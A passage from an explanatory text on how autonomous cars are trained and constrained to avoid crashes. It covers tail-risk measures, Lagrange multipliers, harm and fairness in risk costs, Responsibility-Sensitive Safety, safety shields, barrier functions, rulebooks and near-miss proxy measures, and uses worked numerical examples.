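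A policy that never overtakes also scores zero on this measure, so CVaR alone gives the car no reason to make progress. CVaR is harder to optimise than an average, too. An algorithm can calculate an average return one step at a time, by adding the reward now to the average of what follows. Whether a drive belongs among the worst 5% depends on the whole drive, so CVaR has no such step-by-step breakdown, as *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) explains. The classical solution adds a variable to the description of the situation, which makes the learning problem larger.

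An early use of CVaR in driving applied it to imitation errors. In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, Glassner, Gispan and colleagues at General Motors Israel (2019) trained a neural network to copy a programmed expert driver in TORCS, a racing simulator. The network predicted the car's path for the next 1.5 seconds, and the loss measured the mismatch with the expert's path. Most of the 500,000 samples showed straight road. After ordinary training, the team trained the network for one more pass through the data, using only the worst-predicted tenth of each batch, where curves and overtakes were more common.

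Collisions fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to none in more than 480 miles, on tracks that were empty or had parked cars. At the old rate, the car would have had about four collisions over that distance, so luck probably doesn't explain the drop. But by the rule of three, the new rate could still be as high as 0.6 per 100 miles. The experiment shows that attention to unusual scenes can help a car that learns by imitation, but not that CVaR can teach a car about crashes, because the training data contained an expert's driving and CVaR was never calculated from a crash.

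More recent systems apply CVaR to predicted outcomes. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes an existing planner that proposes 64 paths and changes only how it chooses among them. The system generates four possible futures for each path, predicts a distribution of outcomes, and scores the path by the mean outcome, minus one penalty for a bad tail and another for results that vary between futures. Including the mean preserves the incentive to make progress. On NAVSIM-v1, a benchmark that combines safety, progress and compliance with rules, the score rose from 93.1 to 94.2, compared with 94.8 for human driving. On the benchmark's harder successor, it rose from 48.3 to 51.3.

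*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent reduction in failures, for simulated cars crossing intersections without traffic lights. Its policy maximises the average return over the worst 25% of outcomes (CVaR), and a separate safety filter corrects the policy's actions. The cars still broke a traffic rule or crashed on 4.5% of crossings, about one in 22, compared with 12.4% for a policy trained with a cost limit and 21.1% for one trained on reward alone. On left turns in denser traffic than in training, the failure rates were 7.9%, 23.1% and 35.3%, respectively. The filter accounts for some of the improvement, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of CVaR alone.

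Both systems use tails that are wide compared with the probability of a crash. Zhao and colleagues describe the outcomes of a path by ten quantiles (values that divide the outcomes into equally likely groups) and average the lowest two. Li and colleagues use 32 quantiles, each standing for about 3% of outcomes. A one-in-a-million chance of a crash barely changes either description. These measures can help once the chance of a crash has reached several per cent, but they can't distinguish policy A from policy B.

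### How a Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty

In a constrained Markov decision process the designer chooses the budget and lets the training find the penalty. The usual method introduces a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the policy is simply maximising reward minus λ times cost, so λ does the work of a crash penalty. Training goes round a loop:

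1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the algorithm calculates their average cost.
2. The algorithm subtracts the budget from this average and moves λ in proportion to the difference. If η is the step size, the new λ is λ + η(average cost − d), or zero if that is negative.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and the loop starts again.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost budget of 8. The first earns 90 points at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. Only the second is within budget, but ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first because it earns more points. With a penalty of λ points per unit of cost, the second scores higher when 70 − 5λ exceeds 90 − 12λ, which requires λ to be above 20/7, or about 2.86.

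Let λ start at zero with a step size of 0.2. The first policy is 4 over budget, so λ rises by 0.8 each round and reaches 3.2 after four rounds. Training then switches to the second policy, which is 3 under budget, so λ falls to 2.6 and training switches back to the first. It keeps alternating between the two. The cost averages 8 over many rounds, but the first policy exceeds the limit every time it drives, and on a public road those would be real violations.

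Actual training adjusts the policy more gradually, but the policy can still swing. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that, in simulated driving tasks that included overtaking, violations raised λ so fast that the policy's updates became enormous and its safety oscillated. The paper promotes a rival method and trained each model with a single random seed, so it is evidence that such swings can happen but doesn't establish how often they do.

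A limit on average cost also allows some very costly drives. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained policies in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In the densest traffic, 31.6% of the standard method's 500 test episodes cost more than 100. If more than a quarter of episodes cost over four times the budget, the mean must also be over budget, so the method failed to meet its average limit as well as leaving a long tail.

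Tetteh and Fleming then added a reward for camera views that an image-recognition model matched to descriptions of good driving. The share of very costly episodes fell to 19.4%. But the share of episodes with no cost and almost no return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, which suggests that some of the improvement came from cars that did less. In the lightest traffic, the same change raised the share of very costly episodes from 14.0% to 32.7%. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case of inactivity, in which an agent trained with one of the safe-learning methods used for comparison survived for 9,460 steps by hardly moving.

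Rare crashes also make the multiplier λ hard to adjust. Suppose the cost is 1 per crash, the budget is one crash in a million trips, and the policy meets it exactly. Nearly all batches of 10,000 trips contain no crash, so λ drifts down as if the policy were too cautious, then jumps when a crash occurs. With the multiplier, the designer no longer has to guess the penalty but still needs as much data as before.

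### How badly, and to whom

A cost function that measures risk instead of counting collisions can guide training before a crash happens. Measuring risk requires an estimate of how much harm a possible collision would do.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate it from the change in speed that each road user would undergo. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle a, the change for A is

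Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos a).

If a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. A second formula converts this into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

where c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is struck. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, using the probability of a serious injury as the measure of harm. They left out age and sex on purpose, and they don't try to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

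Their planner generates many possible paths and calculates each person's risk, p × H, on each path. It first sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, as long as others are available. It then picks the cheapest of the rest, counting comfort, progress and

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk per person. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it is lower when risk is shared more equally. J_M depends on the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however improbable. J_R gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, for example because they broke traffic rules. The weights w are for society to decide, and the tests used equal weights.

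Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own were similar under both planners, but those for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical one. However, the harm to other road users in simulated accidents was similar under both planners, which they attributed to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They didn't test the responsibility term because the other traffic didn't react to the car.

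In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the same harm formula as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. They trained policies on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo. The cost was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, so the algorithm stored past moments and replayed more often those whose reward or cost it had predicted badly. It then weighted them to correct for the repetition. The table gives the average modelled risk in 75 new scenarios with the strictest cost limit.

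| What the cost covered in training | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reward only) | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| The car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Everyone's risk, without the extra replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Replaying the rare moments cut the risk to others by more than half. Counting everyone's risk also made the car itself safer than counting only its own, except under the loosest limit, where it made the car less safe. The figures vary widely between scenarios (the figure of 0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074), and they come from the same kind of risk model that the policies trained on, not from counts of crashes. Replay also can't supply examples of a type of danger that the car has never met.

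### Should the car minimise total harm?

The simplest way to combine everyone's risk is to add it up. The case for doing so has four premises.

1. An injury of a given severity is equally bad whoever suffers it.
2. The badness of an outcome is the sum of the injuries in it.
3. When the outcome is uncertain, each possible injury counts in proportion to its probability.
4. Among actions that serve the trip equally well, the car should choose the one with the least expected badness.

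The car should minimise total expected harm, because this gives the fewest injuries, weighted by severity, across everyone on the road. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a passenger or a cyclist would have a reason to choose this objective, and Geisslinger and colleagues cite evidence that most road users prefer it.

The usual objection is to the second premise, because a sum takes no account of who bears the risk. A car with four passengers might be able to reduce each one's risk slightly by moving away from oncoming trucks and closer to a cyclist. If the four small reductions add up to more than the increase in the cyclist's risk, minimizing the sum requires the car to move over every time it passes a cyclist, even though the cyclist gets nothing from the trip and never agreed to the added risk.

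Minimising total harm will usually move risk from the cyclist towards the passengers, because the same collision does far more harm to someone without a car around them. But if there are enough passengers, their combined harm can outweigh the cyclist's. Risks may also even out for most people, who are sometimes passengers and sometimes on foot, but they don't for someone who never travels by car.

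A designer can instead add a term for equality, as Geisslinger and colleagues do. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.010 and a passenger 0.001, and another gives each of them 0.006. The first path has the lower total risk, but the second has the lower score (0.006 against 0.0145) if the score is the average risk plus the difference between the two risks, with equal weights.

With those equal weights, the formula can select, between two otherwise equal paths, the one that is worse for one person and better for no one. If the cyclist's risk stays at 0.010 while the passenger's rises from 0.001 to 0.005, average risk rises by 0.002 but the difference between the two risks falls by 0.004, so the cost goes down. A designer can prevent this by giving average risk more than twice the weight of inequality.

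The responsibility term is meant to stop people from abusing the car's caution, for instance by stepping out in front of it because they know it will brake. But a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life, an example Geisslinger and colleagues discuss. They never let the discount for responsibility reach 100%, so the car always gives some weight to the pedestrian's safety.

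Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, note published criticism that some of Geisslinger's principles can directly oppose each other. Their own objection is that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. If a cyclist is in another driver's blind spot, a car with a clear view of both might underestimate the danger to the cyclist. They simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that averages the risk estimated from the car's perspective and from the other road users' perspectives. Compared with using only the car's perspective, averaging raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Using only the others' perspectives gave the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car. The simulated traffic couldn't respond to the car here either,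 and Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car.

These results suggest that total harm and fairness often conflict only slightly, since a modest increase in the car's risk can reduce the risk to others by more. Where they do conflict, a limit on the risk to any one person addresses the cyclist's complaint more directly than an equality term, because a designer cannot meet the limit by making the passengers worse off. The level of that limit should depend on how much risk people accept.

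### Randomness and ignorance

All of these measures use probabilities, which can express two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in traffic. An oncoming driver may or may not brake, and the developer cannot predict which, however much data it collects. The second is the developer's ignorance, for example of how often drivers brake in that situation, which more data would reduce.

Consider two versions of an overtaking policy, again with invented numbers. The first is known to crash once in a million overtakes. The second has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it crash once in 10,000 overtakes, and otherwise never crashes. For a single overtake, both have a one-in-a-million chance of crashing and the same expected harm, so they either both satisfy or both violate any chance constraint or limit on expected cost.

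If a fleet makes a million overtakes, both versions average one crash. But over the worst 1% of possibilities, the first averages about four crashes and the second 100, because every car in the fleet has the same fault. CVaR therefore captures ignorance if the developer applies it to the whole fleet and includes the chance that the model is wrong. Developers usually calculate it for one trip from one model of traffic, however, and it then covers only randomness. The penalty that Zhao and colleagues put on results that vary between imagined futures has the same limitation, since a single network generates all four.

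Li and colleagues measure ignorance separately. They train five networks to predict the distribution of returns, giving each a different selection of the data and a different fixed random component so that their predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations. The spread within each network's predicted tail represents randomness, and the spread between the networks' averages for that tail represents ignorance. The total uncertainty is the sum of the two variances. When it is unusually high, the safety filter requires a wider margin. The policy maximises the average of the five tail estimates, so the spread between them does not directly affect it.

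Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the training data for all five networks lacked drivers who speed up while being overtaken, all five may predict a safe return to the lane.

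## Fixed rules placed outside the learned part

If a car can't learn from driving records how bad a crash is, engineers can write the safety rules themselves and leave the rest of the policy to learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this in 2016, because a penalty heavy enough to prevent crashes made the returns too noisy to learn from. In their design, a learned component sets short-term goals, called Desires. A non-learned planner then looks for the path that comes closest to them without violating any hard constraints.

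Their example is a double merge, where cars enter a stretch of road from both sides and some must cross to the other side before it ends. The Desires are a target speed, a position across the road in steps of half a lane, and a label for every other car: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it. The planner turns each Desire into a penalty on possible paths. With the label "give way", a path gets no penalty if the car reaches the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other car. Otherwise, the penalty grows the earlier the car arrives. The planner picks the path with the lowest total penalty for the next second, considering only paths that stay on the road and never come close to another car's predicted position at about the same moment.

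With this split, a poor Desire should lead to a clumsy merge rather than a crash. If the learned component selects going ahead of a car that is too close, no permitted path does this, so the planner has to choose a different path. The learned component can then train on rewards for smooth and successful merging, which are available on every drive.

There is little evidence that this works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the learned component by imitation and then in simulation against other trained cars, and they published videos of the result. They call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data. The constraint also depends on predicting where each car will go, so a collision can still happen if a car departs from its predicted path. Their next paper replaced the prediction with an assumed limit on the worst that each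 driver might reasonably do.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye published this model, usually shortened to RSS, in 2017. It is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a version that agrees with how people judge accidents, allows normal driving, and lets engineers prove that a car complies. They started from five rules:

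1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

The first rule requires a safe distance. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. The gap is safe if the rear car can still stop in time:

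d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_front),

or zero if that is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b_own is the least braking it will then apply, and b_front is the hardest braking to expect from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its stopping distance from the higher speed, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

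On a single-lane road, the situation is dangerous whenever the gap is shorter than d_min. The rear car must then make the proper response. For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. On wider roads, two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, since cars side by side in separate lanes are always too close lengthwise.

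The proof that such a car never hits the car in front is an induction:

1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe, and before setting off it has hit nobody.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to zero.
3. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it equals d_min. The formula for d_min already allows for the hardest braking expected of the front car, so a rear car that makes the proper response regains a safe gap or stops before touching it.
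4. The car is then either driving with a safe gap or standing still until it has one. Steps 2 and 3 apply again to the next dangerous situation, and to every one after it.

The car therefore needs to check only the present gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, compares this check to a precondition in computer science, a condition that guarantees a program will run safely if the condition holds at the start. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates the acceleration limit imposed by each one and stays within the strictest.

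This pairwise structure also excludes some sensible behaviour from the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. But the front car might have to brake for a third car at the same time, so the proof would no longer work.

### What the parameters decide

For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 miles per hour), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

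| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 | 1,020 |

(The last column is for a lane full of five-metre cars that all keep exactly this gap.)

Raising the assumed limit on the front car's braking from 8 to 10 reduces the lane's capacity by a tenth and protects against front cars that brake at rates between the two. With no limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow.

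Whoever picks the number decides how much traffic flow to give up for fewer rear-end crashes. A designer who sets a crash penalty makes the same kind of choice, but the choice is harder to see here because the formula contains no crash rate or measure of harm. The rear car's braking affects the safe gap even more than the front car's. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the gap would fall from 40 metres to 13. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

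### Does the proof make the car safe?

The case that a car following RSS is safe has five premises.

1. Other road users stay within the limits set by the parameters.
2. The car perceives their positions and speeds correctly.
3. The car responds in time and brakes at least as hard as the formula requires.
4. If all this holds, a car that always makes the proper response never causes a crash.
5. A car that never causes a crash does acceptably little harm.

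The induction establishes premise 4. The other premises concern people, sensors, brakes and values, so they need evidence or argument of their own.

Drivers sometimes break the limits in premise 1, but this doesn't always lead to a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps the 40-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 6 m/s, or 14 miles per hour. If it holds its speed while responding and then brakes at the same rate, it stops with less than half a metre to spare. *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a method for generating dangerous test scenes, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and derives shorter ones from the physical limits of the cars. But some violations are too large for any such margin, as when the front car runs into a stationary lorry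 and stops far faster than its brakes could stop it.

The proof takes positions and speeds as given, so it does not cover premise 2. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead will calculate that it has plenty of room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can test sensing on recordings, because what a camera records depends little on the car's decisions. They also propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a target of one death in a billion hours. Fewer hours are needed because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two subsystems each fail independently in one hour out of 32,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If heavy rain or low sun affects both at once, this calculation greatly underestimates how often they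 fail together, and joint failures are still rare enough that 100,000 hours of recordings may not contain any.

Premise 3 fails on a slippery road. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the car behind accelerates for half a second and then brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4, the rear car hits the stationary front car at 10.5 m/s, or 23 miles per hour. If a developer instead set b_own for the worst surface the car might meet, such as ice that allows braking of only 1 m/s², the car would always need a gap of about 206 metres at this speed. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies this as a central difficulty for RSS, because varied and uncertain conditions make it hard to ensure safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. Its approach is to match the parameters to more narrowly defined conditions. The remaining risk is that the car uses values meant for conditions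 other than the ones it is in.

Premise 5 is the weakest, because even a car with perfect sensors and brakes can hurt people without being to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches the crossing on green. The car may assume she will stay on the pavement and keep to its normal speed. If she steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, it must brake. If she steps out later and is hit, the car isn't responsible.

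In another example, a car follows a second car along a highway at a safe distance. The second car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary third car. The following car may be unable to avoid it, but under RSS the following car isn't responsible. The driver who swerved responded improperly but wasn't in the crash. Leaving room for a hidden stationary car would take about 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with excellent brakes, and many drivers keep less than that.

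RSS can also blame the wrong party. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a vehicle may help other road users by departing from the proper response. For example, a driver who speeds out of a junction when the rules required her to brake might spare someone else a collision.

Mobileye has two replies. The first is the fifth rule, which requires the car to brake or swerve when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. This covers many mistakes by other people, but it applies only once the situation is dangerous, so it gives the car no reason to slow down beforehand for a distracted teenager at the kerb. The second is that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove even for roads with hidden vehicles.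 But some human drivers won't follow them. Rear-end collisions were common in the California crash reports, and RSS normally blames the driver behind. A fleet that other drivers often hit could comply fully with RSS and still have a poor injury rate, so a developer needs to count those collisions too.

### Shields, barrier functions and rulebooks

Engineers can also add a runtime shield, a program that checks each action a learned policy chooses and vetoes only the unsafe ones. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS can serve as the check. The learned system drives while the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a simple backup controller takes over and makes the proper response, and the learned system resumes once the condition holds with some margin.

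Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, built a shield from predictions instead. Their Honda research vehicle had to turn at a junction without signals, and its policy could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. The shield predicted that every other car would hold its speed, with a margin of error that grew over time. It removed any action that would make the vehicle's predicted position overlap another car's. If no action was left, the vehicle waited.

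Isele and colleagues report learning two styles of turning with no collisions. Each policy trained on 20,000 simulated turns, and even if none ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as one in 6,700 by the rule of three. Their mathematical guarantee is weaker still. Under it, the chance that another car leaves its margin is at most 1/(2κ²), where κ is the width of the margin in standard deviations of random error. In their worked example κ is about 7.6, which gives just under 1%. A guarantee of one in a million would need a κ of 707, and with their random error of three metres the margin would be over two kilometres wide. The true risk may be far lower than the bound, but showing that requires data about how cars move.

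A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers choose a function h of the situation that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They then require

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary van and can brake at 4 m/s². Let h be the gap minus the car's stopping distance, v²/8. With γ at 1 per second, the requirement works out as an acceleration of at most 4(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 50 metres, which gives these limits:

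| Gap to the van | h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 30 m | accelerate by up to 2 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | hold its speed or brake |
| 60 m | 10 m | brake by at least 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | brake by at least 4 m/s² |

A safety filter keeps the learned action if it is within the limit and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action within the limit. RSS would put no limit on the car until the gap became unsafe and would then require full braking at b_own. A larger γ lets the car brake later. The guarantee again depends on the brakes delivering 4 m/s² and, for a moving obstacle, on a limit to what the other driver might do.

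A rulebook ranks rules that may conflict. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) defines a rule as a function that gives each possible drive a violation score, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. To choose between two drives, the planner compares their scores on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Fan and colleagues used the scores, but not the ranking, to train a car's object detector to avoid the errors that lead to unsafe driving. Their four rules covered collisions, clearance from obstacles, unnecessary braking and progress. In simulation, the retrained detectors led to safer driving than ordinary ones.

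### Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped van

Suppose the slow van stops to unload on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. A human driver would usually wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and go round it. A car with the hard constraint "never cross a solid line" will wait until the van leaves.

RSS doesn't prevent the manoeuvre, because none of its five rules concerns lane markings. It has a separate safe distance for cars heading towards each other, which is the total distance they travel while responding and then braking to a stop. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. If the oncoming car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², and the passing car is doing 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 104 metres with the earlier response time and acceleration. If passing takes five seconds, the cars come 150 metres closer, so the road must be clear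 for about 254 metres at the start for neither car to have to brake. Half a second is a quick response for a human, and allowing the oncoming driver 1.5 seconds adds 37 metres to both distances.

A prediction-based shield would also let the car pass once it predicted no oncoming car in the way. But Isele and colleagues' shield falls back on waiting, which is safe at a junction but dangerous when the car is halfway round a van. A shield for passing would have to check before each step that the car can still either finish passing or get back into its lane.

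With barrier functions, the result depends on whether engineers define one for the line. If they do, the car slows to a stop behind the van and stays there. This satisfies every condition, because barrier functions keep a car out of danger but don't ensure that it reaches its destination. If engineers don't define one for the line, another part of the system has to decide when crossing it is justified.

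A rulebook can make that decision only if its scores are well designed. If obeying the solid line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits behind the van for as long as it takes. With the order reversed, the car passes the van but also crosses the line to save one second behind a cyclist. Counting only delays of more than a minute solves this, because a brief wait behind the cyclist then violates no rule and the car stays on its side of the line. The collision rule at the top also needs a threshold. If its score is the probability of a crash, and that probability is one in a million for passing and zero for waiting, the car never passes. The designer has to state how small a risk counts as zero, which is the same decision about progress and risk that the crash penalty required.

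Combining a rulebook with RSS or a barrier function works best for the van. The rulebook determines whether the car may cross the line, and RSS or the barrier function limits how it does so.

### Which assumptions are reasonable?

All of these methods must assume limits on what other people will do. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. It lists the limits that a developer must consider in each of a set of common situations. When the automated vehicle is following another vehicle, the developer needs a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. When it is driving beside another vehicle, the limits include how fast that vehicle may move sideways and how long its driver may take to respond.

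The standard leaves the values to others, and IEEE (2024) followed it with a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate them. Regulators had set very few values by early 2022, and IEEE's overview of the standard cited only two precedents. German rules let a car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which means a gap of 45 metres in the earlier example. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

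The choice matters a great deal for pedestrians. The studies that IEEE reviewed found average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s, but one recorded a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s, and the highest running speed in the review was 12.4 m/s, roughly Usain Bolt's maximum. At these speeds, a pedestrian three metres from the car's path would reach it in 2, 0.65 and 0.24 seconds, so a car that allowed for the highest speed could hardly drive past a pavement.

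Researchers have started to estimate the limits from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) did so for four of the standard's situations. *SafeCast* (2025) forecasts how other road users will move, and infers their acceleration and braking limits from their recent movements to avoid being too cautious. This brings back the problem that fixed rules were meant to avoid, because the hardest braking is rare, so a limit inferred from ordinary traffic will tend to be too low and the resulting gap too short.

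Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, object that limits drawn from data are rigid and can miss events that any driver would anticipate. In their example, a ball rolls into a quiet residential street and a child runs after it. If the data contained no such event, the method would class it as unforeseeable. They prefer a test from negligence law, which requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. With illustrative costs, the burden of stopping for the ball is 28,000 and the expected loss from not stopping is about 1.16 million, so the car should stop. On a busy highway, where stopping suddenly could cause a rear-end crash, the burden is 1.88 million and the expected loss is 870,000, so the car does not have to stop.

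The objection is a good one, although RSS does better than a simple limit derived from data because it gives pedestrians priority on residential streets. The legal test also has a drawback, since it requires a probability of harm for every situation, which is what crash records are least able to provide.

Even well-chosen limits leave much uncovered. The standard excludes perception and prediction errors and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, according to *WG*, the page of the IEEE working group responsible for it.

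### What the rules cost and what they save

*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) compared an RSS rule with fixed separation distances in simulations of air taxis flying one behind another. When all the aircraft kept to the speed limits, both methods prevented collisions, but RSS needed longer gaps between arrivals and longer flights than any fixed separation below 800 metres. When some aircraft exceeded the limits, a fixed separation of 200 metres led to collision rates of 20% to 24%, while RSS prevented all collisions. With six or more aircraft, the fixed separation had to be at least 1,200 metres to do the same.

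RSS slowed normal traffic compared with the shorter separations, and its benefit appeared when a vehicle broke the speed limit. The proof predicts no collisions for vehicles that meet its assumptions, so the collision-free simulation is weak evidence about real vehicles with faulty sensors or worn brakes. The simulation also used air corridors, which have no pedestrians, junctions or parked vans.

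The evidence for cars is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues combined their safety filter with a tail-risk objective, so the filter's share of the improvement is unknown. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) compared several methods for responding when another car cuts in. It found that a model of a careful human driver often braked earlier and drove less smoothly than RSS, which suggests that RSS isn't the most cautious option. But the paper promotes its own method, and the comparison is qualitative.

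Isele and colleagues measured braking by other traffic and the distance to the nearest car, but they started timing only when the shield first classified a turn as safe. Their results therefore leave out the time the car spent waiting before that, which is a large part of a shield's drawback in heavy traffic. Measuring the full disadvantages would require running the same policy with and without the shield, timing every trip from when the car reaches the junction, and including some drivers who break the assumed limits.

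## Near misses and other proxy measures

A proxy measure is a frequent, observable quantity, such as a near miss, that engineers use in place of crashes. For the bold overtaking policy, an algorithm needed four million attempts to estimate the 0.05 points per attempt lost to crashes. Suppose the policy also has a near miss once in 1,000 attempts, and one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash. A penalty of 50 per near miss then lowers the policy's score by the same 0.05 points per attempt on average, and the algorithm can estimate this loss equally well from only 4,000 attempts.

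The saving depends on knowing how often near misses become crashes. If the penalty assumes one in 1,000 but the true rate is one in 10,000, the penalty is ten times too heavy. If the rate differs between driving policies, the penalty may rank them wrongly.

RAND calls crashes, injuries and deaths lagging measures. It contrasts them with leading measures, which it defines as "proxy measures of driving behaviors correlated to safety outcomes" (quoted in Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026, *From Lagging to Leading*). Correlation may be enough for predicting crashes, but it isn't enough for training a policy to improve the measure, because training can break the correlation.

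### What the common proxies measure and miss

In the table, d is the gap between two cars in the same lane, v_r is the rear car's speed, and v_f is the front car's speed.

| Proxy | Definition | A danger it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | d/(v_r − v_f), or infinite if the rear car isn't faster | Following two metres behind at equal speed |
| Time headway | d/v_r | A stationary car ahead |
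| Post-encroachment time | Time from one road user leaving a shared spot to another entering it | An emergency stop just short of a pedestrian |
| Required deceleration | (v_r − v_f)²/(2d) | Ice |
| Hard braking | Decelerations beyond a set limit, per mile | A pedestrian the car never detects |
| Disengagements | Switches from automated to human control, per mile | An operator who should have taken over but didn't |

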